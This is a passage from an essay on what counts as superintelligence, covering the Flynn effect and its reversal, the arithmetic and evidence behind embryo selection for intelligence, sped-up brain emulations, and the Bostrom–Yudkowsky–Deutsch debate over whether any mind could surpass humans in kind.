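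Pietschnig and Voracek found the opposite and concluded that the gains were not in *g*. But their result depends on how they ranked the tests. They assumed that knowledge tests have the highest *g* loadings and fluid reasoning tests the lowest, whereas Jensen put matrix puzzles at the top. With his ranking, the same gains would look much more like a rise in *g*.

Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, instead estimated the loadings from their own data, the scores of 1,187 twins from the area around Louisville, Kentucky, who took three successive versions of a children's intelligence test between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later scored about three points higher, both on the full test and on the common factor. But the gain on eight of the eleven subtests differed from what the loading predicted. Scores on coding, a speed test in which children match symbols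 to numbers, rose by about five points a decade, while vocabulary scores showed no clear gain. In general, scores rose more than predicted on the puzzles and less than predicted on the verbal subtests. A model with a single common factor fitted these data rather poorly, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

Some critics call such gains "hollow", meaning that people have improved at particular tasks without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reject the label, arguing that *g* is a statistical construct and should not be equated with intelligence. They add that the harm from iodine deficiency does not follow *g*-loadings exactly either, and nobody dismisses it for that reason. This is a fair defence of the gains' importance, but an important gain can still be too uneven to meet the breadth requirement in Bostrom's definition.

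The same questions may also measure different things in different generations. A test has measurement invariance if people of equal ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to. If a vocabulary test from 1954 includes words that have since gone out of use, the average score will fall even if young men today know as many words as their grandfathers did. More guessing can raise the average without any gain in ability, since people who guess on a multiple-choice test will usually beat equally able people who leave blanks. *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (2004) explains that researchers can attribute a gain to the underlying abilities if invariance holds. Pietschnig and Voracek think that guessing contributed to the Flynn effect but was not its main cause, because scores were already rising before multiple-choice tests with tight time limits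 became common.

Norway's armed forces have given young men the same test every year since 1954, with sections on pattern puzzles, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. In *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025) found that the gains in scores did not translate uniformly into a rise in general ability. They suggest that particular abilities improved and that the test's properties changed over the years. They warn against using the scores to compare generations without allowing for the changes in the test.

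Specialisation could explain how scores rise without a matching rise in *g*. Oberleiter and colleagues compare it to a decathlete who concentrates on one event. His total may go up for a while, but his results in the ten events become less closely related. Modern schools and jobs may reward people for developing some abilities much further than others. An earlier Austrian study fits this account, since scores rose on every subtest while the correlations among subtests weakened by up to 7 per cent. Oberleiter and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers whom the military tested between 1992 and 2016. They found gains on most subtests but no weakening of the correlations. The sample was small, though, and everyone in it had passed a demanding selection process, so the result is weak evidence about the wider population.

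Bostrom's drug improves every kind of thinking by the same small amount, whereas the Flynn effect was a large average gain that varied greatly between abilities. Measuring the overall gain requires deciding how much vocabulary matters compared with pattern puzzles, which is the weighting problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. A rise in IQ scores also cannot show whether people gained in wisdom or social skill.

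### The reversal

The rise has slowed, stopped or reversed in some countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites one review that found falling scores in seven European countries and a later synthesis that found them in thirteen countries on four continents.

Some researchers blamed genetics, suggesting that less able parents were having more children and that improvements in schools and nutrition had hidden the effect until they ended. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this idea in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), using the conscription scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Average scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later.

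Bratsberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, explains how comparing brothers can separate the possible causes. Parents do not pass on better genes to their younger sons while the national average is rising and worse genes while it is falling. A trend caused by changes in which families had children should therefore disappear when researchers compare full brothers. Instead, after Bratsberg and Rogeberg adjusted for birth order and for the tendency of high scorers to have somewhat lower-scoring brothers, the trend within families matched the trend across families, including the turning point. They also found that more men had no score in the later years and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the raw averages understated the decline.

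This is strong evidence that something in the environment caused both the rise and the fall, although the study does not identify it. The study also does not show that ability itself fell. If the vocabulary questions became outdated, a younger brother would do worse on them than an older one even with an equally large vocabulary. Nordmo and colleagues found that the Norwegian decline came mainly from word comprehension and numerical reasoning, which is consistent with outdated questions but also with a generation that relies on calculators for arithmetic. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, points out that a measurement problem does not rule out a real decline as well.

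Trends varied among the other Nordic countries. According to the same review, Danish scores stagnated or slipped in the 1990s, Finnish scores rose until 1997 and then fell, and Swedish spatial scores rose from the 1970s to the early 1990s while verbal scores stayed flat.

In the United States, scores are still rising but more slowly. Winter and colleagues compared the scores of 186 people who took both the 2008 and 2024 versions of the main adult intelligence test. The difference implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade, compared with the usual 3. A separate comparison with 98 sixteen-year-olds gave the same figure. Both samples were small, and neither included younger children.

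The newest results suggest small changes in different directions. *No Age of Inattention* (Pietschnig et al., 2026) compared Austrian adults tested in 2025 with matching samples from the early 2000s on three tests of attention. Selective attention improved by 0.12 standard deviations (about 2 points on an IQ scale), the ability to ignore distracting information hardly changed, and sustained attention may have declined by 0.27 (about 4 points). With changes this small, it makes little difference whether the human baseline for superintelligence is the population of 2000 or 2025. A baseline of 1910 would be about two standard deviations lower, at least on the abilities that IQ tests measure.

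## Choosing embryos for higher intelligence

The twentieth-century rise in IQ scores came from changes in how people lived. Genetic selection could also raise intelligence, in principle by much more. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and then transfer an embryo to the womb. Before choosing an embryo, they can take a few cells from each, read the DNA and rule out those with certain inherited diseases. Some parents now use the same kind of test to look for the one with the highest predicted intelligence.

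In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Bostrom and Carl Shulman estimated that selection could add from about 4 IQ points to more than 100. The low end is roughly the gain from giving iodine to a child who lacks it.

### The best of ten embryos

A couple's embryos differ because each one inherits a random half of each parent's genes. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly, and their combined effect varies among the embryos along a bell curve. Compared with picking an embryo at random, picking the highest one brings an expected gain of

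gain = *s* × *E*(*n*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among the couple's embryos, and *E*(*n*) is how many standard deviations above average the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve will be, on average. *E* is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

Shulman and Bostrom used 7.5 points for *s*. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 across the population, so its variance is 225. They assumed that someone who knew the effects of all the common variants could account for half of this variance, or 112.5. Genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people, which leaves 56.25, whose square root is 7.5.

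| Selection | Gain in IQ points | Where it would put a child who would otherwise score 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | ahead of 61% of people |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | ahead of 78% |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | ahead of 89% |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | ahead of 95% |
| Best of 10, for five generations | under 65 | at most, ahead of all but 1 person in 136,000 |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | under 130 | possibly ahead of everyone who has ever lived |

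The benefit of each extra embryo shrinks quickly. A second embryo to choose from adds 4.2 IQ points, but going from 100 embryos to 1,000 adds only 5.5. Even choosing the best of 1,000 would add less than the rise in average scores over the twentieth century. If the parents were average, the child would score about 20 points below the bottom of the range for Roe's typical eminent scientist.

Selecting over several generations produces larger gains, because the chosen embryos grow up and have children with one another, which brings together favourable variants that no single couple had. But each round of selection leaves less variation for the next, so the real gains would be smaller than the figures of 65 and 130.

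### How accurate are the predictions?

The table assumes a perfect predictor, which nobody has. Companies use a polygenic score, which adds up the estimated effects of a large number of variants in a person's DNA. If a score accounts for a share *r* of the variance in IQ, the spread among siblings becomes

*s* = 15 × √(*r*/2)

The gain is proportional to the square root of the variance that the score explains, so a score that explains 12.5 per cent of the variance, a quarter of what Shulman and Bostrom assumed, still gives half the gain.

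In 2013 the best genetic score accounted for about 2.5 per cent of the variance in intelligence, enough for a gain of 2.6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen reviewed the data available in 2016 for *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, and put the gain from the best of ten at about 3 points with the best existing score and 9 points at most. Shai Carmi and colleagues later simulated the embryos of real and invented couples and also found a gain of about 3 points for the best of ten, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the gain fell to 2.5 points with five embryos.

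A score can also look more useful than it is. Researchers often test scores on unrelated people, who differ in upbringing as well as in genes. If a variant happens to be more common among families who live near good schools, it will predict children's test results even when it has no effect on the brain. But it won't help a couple choose between their embryos, because the children would all go to the same schools. To find out whether a score would help with that choice, researchers need to test whether it predicts which of two siblings will do better.

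The geneticist Sasha Gusev argues in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* that embryo selection offers little benefit by this test. He starts from a large sibling study by Howe and colleagues (2022), which found that common variants explain only 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families. He estimates from this that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 6 IQ points, even with the best possible score of this kind. For comparison, he notes that when people retake an IQ test after 30 days, their two results differ by 8 points on average.

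The embryo-testing company Herasight has more recently reported a stronger genetic score, which it tried on 4,642 pairs of siblings in Britain who had taken a short reasoning test. The score's correlation with the test results was 0.41 when comparing people from different families and 0.36 when comparing siblings, so it kept most of its predictive power within families. By the formula above, using this score to choose among ten embryos would gain 5.8 points, which is just within Gusev's limit.

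Herasight thinks the true figure is higher. The test had only 13 questions, and when people take it twice, their scores correlate at only 0.61. Correcting for this noise raises the sibling correlation to about 0.45 and the gain to about 7 points. The correction is standard, and it makes sense here because parents care about a child's ability, not her luck on one short test. But it assumes that whatever is stable in the scores is general intelligence, which is a strong assumption for a 13-question test.

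There are other reasons for caution. Lin and colleagues (2025) used a different sample and found a larger drop from comparisons between families to comparisons between siblings. Herasight kept its exact method secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders cannot fully check its figures. One of the three scientists who reviewed the work for a journal wanted the editors to reject it unless the company published the details. The score was also weaker for people without European ancestry. Its effect was 66 per cent as large in African Americans and 59 per cent as large in a small group of East Asian Americans.

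Nucleus Genomics, another company, offers predictions of intelligence, height and eye colour, as CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026). Its model projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026). This is probably the gap between the highest and lowest embryos, in which case choosing the highest would gain half that, about 7 points, over a random embryo. If it is the gap between the highest embryo and the average, the model would have to outperform Shulman and Bostrom's perfect predictor, which gives a gain of 11.5 points.

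| Predictor | Share of IQ variance | Spread among siblings (IQ points) | Gain from the best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's perfect predictor | 50% | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| Branwen's upper bound | 33% | 6.1 | 9 |
| Herasight's score, corrected for noise | 20% | 4.8 | 7 |
| Gusev's upper bound | 14% | 4.0 | 6 |
| Herasight's score, uncorrected | 13% | 3.8 | 6 |
| Best score in 2013 | 2.5% | 1.7 | 2.6 |

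Enthusiasts and critics disagree less about the numbers than their tone suggests. *How to Make Superbabies*, which argues for editing genes instead of choosing embryos, estimates that the best of 500 embryos would score about 12 points above the parents. Gusev's 14 per cent gives the same gain for 500 embryos. He treats this as the most that anyone could achieve, whereas the enthusiasts think current data are good enough.

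Few couples have even ten embryos. *What embryo selection can't do (yet)* estimates that one round of egg collection and testing can cost about $30,000 and might yield three to five embryos, each with a 50 to 60 per cent chance of leading to a birth. If the best embryo fails, the parents have to use the second best. For four embryos ranked by Herasight's corrected score, the average gain falls from about 5 points to less than 3 if each has a 55 per cent chance of leading to a birth. Parents who choose an embryo today can therefore expect a gain about as large as an iodine-deficient child gets from iodine.

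### Ten generations in a few years

Selection over ten human generations would take two or three centuries. Shulman proposed a shortcut in 2009, which he and Bostrom call iterated embryo selection. It has four steps:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and keep the ones with the highest scores.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into sperm and eggs, which might take six months or less.
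3. Fertilise the eggs with the sperm to make a new batch of embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large, and only then transfer an embryo to a womb.

According to *iterated embryo selection*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, the second step is the main technical obstacle. Scientists have produced fertile mice this way, but doing it reliably and safely with human cells is much harder. The children would also still take twenty years to grow up, and they would be less closely related to the people who raised them because the process needs many donors to avoid inbreeding.

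Shulman and Bostrom also guessed how each kind of selection would change society. If more than 90 per cent of parents chose the best of two embryos, learning disabilities would become much rarer, and by the second generation more than twice as many people would have very high IQs. If they chose the best of 100, scores typical of eminent scientists would be at least ten times as common within one generation. For iterated selection, Shulman and Bostrom's whole forecast was "posthumanity", even if only 10 per cent of parents took part.

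### Where Bostrom starts to use the word

In his 2014 book, Bostrom says that better schooling and nutrition will certainly not produce superintelligence. He does not use the word for children chosen from a few embryos, or even from a thousand. He first uses it when discussing iterated selection, which he thinks could produce people whose average intelligence equals or slightly exceeds that of the most intelligent person in history. He says a large population of them, with the culture, education and communications to match, might be a collective superintelligence. He does not say that each member would be superintelligent.

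Later in the chapter, he says that if scientists could also write DNA from scratch and remove harmful mutations, it might be possible to make new people "on average smarter than any human who has yet existed". He thinks biological enhancement could then probably reach "at least weak forms of superintelligence". By "weak" he presumably means near the bottom of the range of superintelligence. The word cannot have its 1998 meaning here, a human-like mind that runs faster, because these people would also think better.

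His caution fits the definitions. Someone slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person in history is far above the typical human, so she could reasonably be called a superintelligence if the baseline is "humans". But the 1998 definition requires a superintelligence to be "much smarter than the best human brains", and she is only slightly smarter.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), the philosopher David Pearce imagines future parents raising a child smarter than Einstein and more creative than Shakespeare, but he calls this child a "transhuman supergenius" rather than a superintelligence. He expects superintelligence only after many generations of enhanced people have redesigned their successors, which he thinks will take hundreds and perhaps thousands of years.

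Other advocates of enhancement call some methods "strong", which can be confusing next to Bostrom's "weak forms". In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen uses "strong" to describe how far a method can push a genome towards a high polygenic score. He counts some ways of selecting whole chromosomes as "quite strong". Branwen estimates that a method of this kind would add about two standard deviations, or 30 IQ points. A child who would otherwise have been average would still score below Roe's typical scientist, so a strong method need not produce anyone outside the human range.

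### What would an IQ of 1,000 mean?

The physicist Stephen Hsu gave a much larger estimate in "Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming" (2014). He suggested that a person with the best version of every relevant gene might be about 100 standard deviations above average, which he translated into an IQ of more than 1,000.

The figure of 100 standard deviations comes from a simple model. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect intelligence, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common, and that all the effects are the same size. Inheriting them is then like tossing 10,000 coins, with heads for the better version. People get 5,000 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and almost everyone gets between 4,800 and 5,200. Someone with 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Natural inheritance never comes close to this result, but a technology that could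 choose the version of each variant might.

An IQ score shows how a person ranks against others, though, and too few people have ever lived for anyone to rank at 1,000. If all of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived had taken the same test, the bell curve would put the highest score at about 200, only five points above the highest expected among people alive today. An IQ of 1,000 would correspond to one person in 10<sup>784</sup>, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Hsu acknowledged that IQ scores may have no meaning in this range, but he was confident that such a person would be far more capable than anyone who has ever lived.

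That depends on whether the small effects keep adding up. Height also depends on thousands of genetic variants, and the same model predicts that a man with all the tall versions would be nearly nine metres tall. His heart and bones would fail long before he reached that height, and the brain may have limits too. The effects do seem to add up over smaller ranges. The basketball player Shawn Bradley is 2.29 metres tall, about seven standard deviations above average, and researchers found that he had inherited an unusually large number of ordinary height-raising variants. Breeders have also moved some traits, such as the oil content of maize, far beyond their original range. Iterated selection could therefore plausibly produce someone a few standard deviations more intelligent than anyone before her, but nobody knows what would happen at 100 standard deviations.

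Bradley's height is easy to check with a tape measure. To give someone an IQ of 250, psychologists would need problems that nobody else could solve and a norm group of people like her, but that group's average score would be 100 by definition. They would learn more from tasks with natural units, such as how long she takes to learn a language or how many errors she makes in a long proof. They would also have to test abilities that the test used for selection left out, since ten rounds of selection might raise the test score much more than judgement or tact.

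### An ultraintelligent wasp

In the comments on *SRG 4*, one participant asks whether Good's argument about machines that design better machines also applies to humans. In that version, an ultraintelligent person would be far better than everyone else at improving people, so she could produce even better people, who could do the same, and ordinary people would soon be left far behind.

Another participant replies with the example of an ultraintelligent wasp. It might be far better than a typical wasp at everything wasps use their brains for, and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a more intelligent creature. A creature can far surpass its own kind without reaching the absolute level of ability that Good's conclusion requires.

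The example is less damaging to the argument about people, because people have already started working on ways to raise human intelligence. They iodise salt, have worked out some of the genetics of intelligence, and can grow embryos in a dish. An ultraintelligent person could build on this work, but she would also need laboratories, money and willing parents, and her intelligence would not make children grow up any faster. Each round of enhancement would take at least twenty years to produce a working scientist, which is why Bostrom expects biological enhancement to be more gradual than progress in machine intelligence. Someone could therefore meet the definition of superintelligence without setting off the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

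### Too little time to learn everything

The objection about von Neumann, from the same discussion, is that even a person three standard deviations above him would lack the time and memory to be an expert in every field at once. The participant accepted that she could probably master any single field better than any other human, given some time to study it. If von Neumann's ability was one in a million, his IQ would be about 171 and hers about 216, which is higher than anyone has probably ever scored.

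Suppose an ordinary expert needs ten years to reach the top of a field and she needs only one. In a working life of forty years she could reach the top of forty fields, provided she forgot nothing and the early fields did not advance while she studied the later ones. Universities teach hundreds of subjects. To lead in virtually all of them at once, she would have to be much more intelligent than she needs to be to lead in any one of them. The participant compares this to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. Passing takes human-like reasoning, but also a talent for inventing a consistent life story, which is a different and perhaps unnecessary skill.

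We could avoid the problem by taking the definition to mean what a mind can do after a fair chance to prepare. That seems right for some cases. A brilliant mind that had not yet read anything would do badly at almost every task, but it would be odd to deny that it was intelligent. But then we have to say how much preparation is fair. If we allow one year per field, the woman in the example qualifies in every field, although she will never be the best in more than forty of them. If she has to be the best in all of them at the same time, she fails, and making her a little cleverer would not help much. She would need more hours in the day, or a brain that did more work per hour.

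## A human mind run a thousand times faster

The *FAQ* that Bostrom posted in 1998 describes scanning a person's brain closely enough to reproduce its computations on a computer, then running the copy a thousand times faster than the original. The copy thinks in the same way as the person did, but she finishes a year of thought in 8 hours and 46 minutes. Everything around her seems to happen a thousand times more slowly. If a colleague takes a minute to answer her question, the wait feels to her like nearly seventeen hours.

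Bostrom called a sped-up human mind a "weak superintelligence" and reserved "strong superintelligence" for one that is also better in kind. In 2014 he used the terms "speed superintelligence" and "quality superintelligence." He said the line between weak and strong might not be clear. If such a line exists above the human level, it would be an obvious place for superintelligence to begin.

### What the extra time is worth

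Speed removes much of the difficulty of learning everything. If the original was an ordinary expert who needed ten years to reach the top of a field, the copy would need less than four days, and could work through three hundred fields in three years. By then she would have studied for 3,000 years, which is a lot for a human memory to hold. In *Technological Singularity*, another version of his NASA talk, Vinge (1993) predicted that a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

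She would also spend a great deal of time waiting. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, contrasts theoretical mathematicians, who can go as fast as they can think, with particle physicists, who have to wait for somebody to build an accelerator. He suspects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would just be twice as frustrated about telescope time. If a person spends a share *w* of her working time waiting for things that thinking cannot hurry, her copy finishes the same work sooner by a factor of

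speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/1000)

| Share of working time that goes on waiting | How much faster the copy finishes |
|---|---|
| none | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 10% | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

The copy would therefore have an enormous lead over humans in mathematics but a modest one in much of experimental science, which makes it harder to say that she greatly exceeds them in virtually all domains.

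It also matters whose brain the scientists copy. By the definition in EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a fast copy of a typical person would count as superintelligent. But a typical person working alone for a thousand years might still not come up with the theory of relativity. If the standard is the best human brains, a typical person's copy is a doubtful case, and a copy of von Neumann would be a much better candidate. The sorites argument about the drugs used a thousandfold gain as its clear case of superintelligence, but the case is less clear if the whole gain is in speed.

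### How "weak" and "strong" changed meaning

Vinge had already drawn the same distinction in 1993, under the names weak and strong "superhumanity".

Later uses differ from the 1998 sense. Bostrom expected biological enhancement to produce "weak forms of superintelligence". The superintelligence page on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, departs further by dividing minds according to their origin. There, a weak superintelligence is developed from humans, whether by copying brains, connecting them to computers or altering genes, while a strong one does not share the architecture of the human brain.

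A person with much better genes could therefore be a strong superintelligence in the 1998 sense, because she thinks better, but a weak one in LessWrong's sense, because she is still human. A program built quite unlike a brain that thought faster than we do, but no better, would be weak in the 1998 sense and strong in LessWrong's.

### The dog argument

Vinge asks whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. Bostrom writes in his FAQ that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. People must therefore differ from dogs in something besides speed, and perhaps some other mind differs from ours in the same way.

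The conclusion about dogs is hard to deny. In a later version of the FAQ, Bostrom (2003) extends it to humans only by analogy, saying there "might be" kinds of smartness that even very fast human brains could not reach. He suggests that a larger or better-connected brain might be enough to reach some of them. A difference in amount between two brains can therefore produce a difference in kind between their minds. The difference is one of kind because one mind can do things the other never could, however long it had.

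The analogy fails if people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not and there is no further threshold. The best-known argument that this is the last threshold comes from the theory of computation.

### Genius dogs

In 1997, Bostrom asked a mailing list whether a large enough increase in speed alone would turn a human brain, or a dog's, into a superintelligence. He argued that it could in both cases.

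His argument used the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape, one square at a time, by following a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. According to the Church-Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a universal machine can carry out any computation that a mechanical process can. The table of rules can be short, and *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) mentions universal machines with fewer than two dozen rules.

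A person of normal intelligence can follow two dozen rules. Bostrom argued that, with enough scrap paper, time and patience, she could therefore carry out any computation, including whatever a superintelligence does when it thinks. If somebody sped her up enough and gave her the right program, she could be a superintelligence. He guessed that the program might be short enough to memorise. He also described a way to get dogs to perform at the level of a genius.

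Yudkowsky (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the program would be superintelligent, not the human or dog carrying out its steps. He thought Bostrom had made much the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside think he understands the language. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. The standard reply is that the man is only part of a system, and any understanding belongs to the whole.

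Yudkowsky's answer seems right, and the definition of superintelligence depends on it. If what people could eventually compute on paper made them superintelligent, every patient adult would already qualify. Bostrom still used the scrap-paper argument in 2003, but only to question whether the line between weak and strong superintelligence is clear-cut.

### Computing something and understanding it

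"Enough time" can mean a very long time. Bostrom's 2003 FAQ says common estimates of the brain's processing power range from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> instructions a second. A person working on paper at one instruction a second would need about three million years to reproduce one second of brain activity on the lower estimate, and three billion on the higher. A copy running a thousand times faster would still need about 3,000 years on the lower estimate.

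She would also have to want to do it. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), the physicist David Deutsch discusses whether people could act as universal constructors, machines that can carry out any physically possible task on instruction. He thinks not, because people may not want to follow arbitrary instructions for an arbitrarily long time. That concern surely applies to a task that would take several million years of work on scrap paper.

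But unlimited time and patience would not produce understanding. Yudkowsky imagines an immortal person who cannot learn linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices. She could in principle simulate von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, and the simulation would do excellent linear algebra. She would understand none of it, because nothing in her own brain would be suited to representing the ideas. Yudkowsky says the same of an immortal mouse. If even a mouse can pass the threshold for computing anything computable, then passing it is no sign of intelligence, and much better minds are still possible.

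### Deutsch: people are already universal

Deutsch agrees that following rules is not the same as understanding, but he denies that any mind could be better than ours in kind. *Book Review: The Beginning of Infinity* explains that he starts from people's ability to run any program, given pencil, paper and time. A games console can be made to do that too, so he adds that people are "universal explainers", meaning they can create new explanations, which he considers the source of all knowledge.

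The argument from computing is that no computer can perform more kinds of computation than a universal one. A general-purpose computer can run a word processor, which a pocket calculator cannot, but upgrading to a newer general-purpose computer only adds speed and memory. Deutsch told the Dwarkesh Podcast that our own hardware limits are also limits of speed and memory, and that technology can add to both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. *The end of radical concept nativism* gives some academic support to the first part of this view by arguing that people could not reason about universal systems as they do unless they were universal themselves.

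Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that if some part of nature were forever beyond human understanding, it would be no different from the supernatural. History partly supports this view. People learn quantum mechanics with much the same brains that their ancestors used to hunt mammoths, so apparent limits of the human mind have often been gaps in knowledge.

The usual objection is that people are not universal, because a truly universal machine has unlimited memory. A contributor to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that a limit on how much a mind can hold also limits which theories it can entertain, so a difference in amount becomes a difference in kind. Deutsch's answer, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, is that his own computer also has a finite memory but behaves exactly like a universal machine as long as nobody uses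 it for anything that reaches the limit.

The two sides disagree about whether human thinking ever reaches the limit. People can store as much as they like in notebooks, but to see how several ideas fit together they have to hold them in mind at once, and they can manage only about four unrelated items. They get round this by packing many things into one, as a mathematician does when she treats a long theorem as a single fact. This has worked remarkably well so far, but nobody has shown that it would work for every idea.

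The novelist Greg Egan named a view like Deutsch's in *Schild's Ladder* (2002), where a "General Intelligence Theorem" states that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. His characters include human-level minds on very fast computers, but no superintelligences. Yudkowsky objects that many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and that some probably never could. A defender of Deutsch's view can blame poor teaching, too little time or a lack of interest. The thousandfold copy could test this, since she could spend a century on linear algebra in about five weeks. If she still didn't understand it despite good teaching and strong motivation, at least one human mind would not be universal.

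### Bostrom: minds that could do what no human can

Bostrom thinks that a quality superintelligence could solve problems that people cannot solve in practice, much as people can solve problems that chimpanzees cannot. In his 2014 book, he suggests that such problems might have many parts that depend on one another, with no steps that anyone could check separately, and might require new ways of representing things that are too deep or complicated for people to find. He suggests that these may include some scientific breakthroughs and the oldest problems of philosophy, a field in which he compares our most celebrated thinkers to dogs walking on their hind legs.

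Yudkowsky sets out the case against the comparison with chimpanzees before giving his own view. People went to the Moon and chimpanzees did not, but there are far more people, and they can talk, write and build on what earlier generations learned. One person raised without any of this would not get far. If most of our advantage comes from sharing knowledge, and our species has already crossed the threshold for doing that, a better brain might not bring another advantage as large.

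But sharing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation. Chimpanzees cannot represent the number thirty-seven, and Yudkowsky's imagined objector doubts that they would understand linear algebra in a million years even if somebody could transfer skills directly between their brains. Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but he is very sceptical that a species as young as ours has already crossed all the big ones.

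Bostrom has another argument that does not depend on other species. Some people of normal intelligence have congenital amusia, which leaves them unable to recognise or hum a simple tune. Their general intelligence does not make up for this, which suggests that recognising tunes depends on dedicated brain circuits. There could be other such abilities that no human has ever had, and nobody would notice they were missing. This is probably the best argument for quality superintelligence, because it starts from real differences between human minds. Deutsch could reply that a person with amusia can still identify a tune by having a computer analyse the sound, and can understand everything there is to know about it. That is true, but the person would identify the tune slowly and with outside help, and Bostrom's definition concerns how well a mind performs.

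We would find it hard to notice such a gap in ourselves. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy points out that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, because including others would be pointless. High scores on every test therefore cannot show that human intelligence is universal.

### Is the advantage only better equipment?

A recent critic of the word "superintelligence" takes a position close to Deutsch's. He argues that when researchers explain what would make a future system superior, they mention faster processing, more memory and instant sharing of knowledge, which are all better equipment for the same kind of thinking. A dragster is faster than a bicycle, but both are wheeled transport. He proposes eight basic ways in which any mind can deal with conflicting demands or incomplete information, and cannot conceive of a ninth.

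The critic is right about many of the lists. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists six advantages of digital minds over biological ones: faster input and output, faster processing, larger memory, the ability to move between computers, exact copying, and rapid sharing of experience. All six are equipment in the critic's sense.

But his reasoning would also apply to dogs. A dog divides up its effort, changes its mind about a strange noise and finds another way round a fence, so a sufficiently general list of the ways minds cope would cover both dogs and people. By that standard, people would differ from dogs only in being better equipped. A dog would have no idea what it was missing, so our inability to conceive of a ninth way is weak evidence that there is none.

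He also argues that any expert can explain anything to a motivated learner who has enough time, so any results that a system could not in principle explain to us would not be products of intelligence at all. Yampolskiy disagrees in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), arguing that a full explanation of some decisions could require more intelligence than the smartest human has. His evidence is that harder courses of study demand more able students. This shows that ability matters when time is limited, as it is at a university, but it doesn't show what students could learn in a thousand years.

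Even if the critic is right that a mind could in principle explain each of its steps to us, we might never be able to think as it does. Teachers sometimes fail, and an explanation that takes longer than a lifetime is useless to anyone living at normal speed. A person can also check every line of a long proof and still not see why the theorem is true.

Even if he is right about everything, he has refuted only quality superintelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence by how well a mind performs, whatever produces that performance, so a mind that greatly outperformed us through speed and memory alone would still qualify.

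### A natural boundary

If Bostrom is right, some ideas are beyond every human, however much time they have. In a series of minds, each very slightly better than the last, one would then be the first that could grasp such an idea, just as one of our ancestors must have been the first to grasp the number thirty-seven. That would be a reason to draw the line at that mind, and it would undermine the sorites argument, which depends on no step being special.

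The boundary might not be perfectly sharp. Children learn what numbers are over several years, and a species may also acquire an ability gradually. In 1951 Good suggested that a machine would probably go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior when it could do its own programming. But machines took over programming bit by bit, and no single moment was obviously the one Good had in mind. Compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, came first. Genewein and colleagues now mention an AI that converted a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks.

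Yudkowsky proposes a higher threshold, the ability to rewrite one's own source code to create new ways of representing any problem. A fast copy of a human might gain this ability through research. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom thinks that speed, collective and quality superintelligences could each eventually create the others, so each can indirectly do what the others can. The researcher J. Storrs Hall is more careful. He writes that people may be able to build a mind equal to their own even if neither they nor that mind can keep improving minds indefinitely.

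A mind could also cross a natural boundary and still not meet Bostrom's definition. *Superintelligence 5* describes a quality superintelligence as able to do things humans cannot, but not necessarily better at the things humans can do. An otherwise ordinary person who could grasp one wholly new kind of idea would be different in kind from everyone else, but would not exceed them in virtually all domains.

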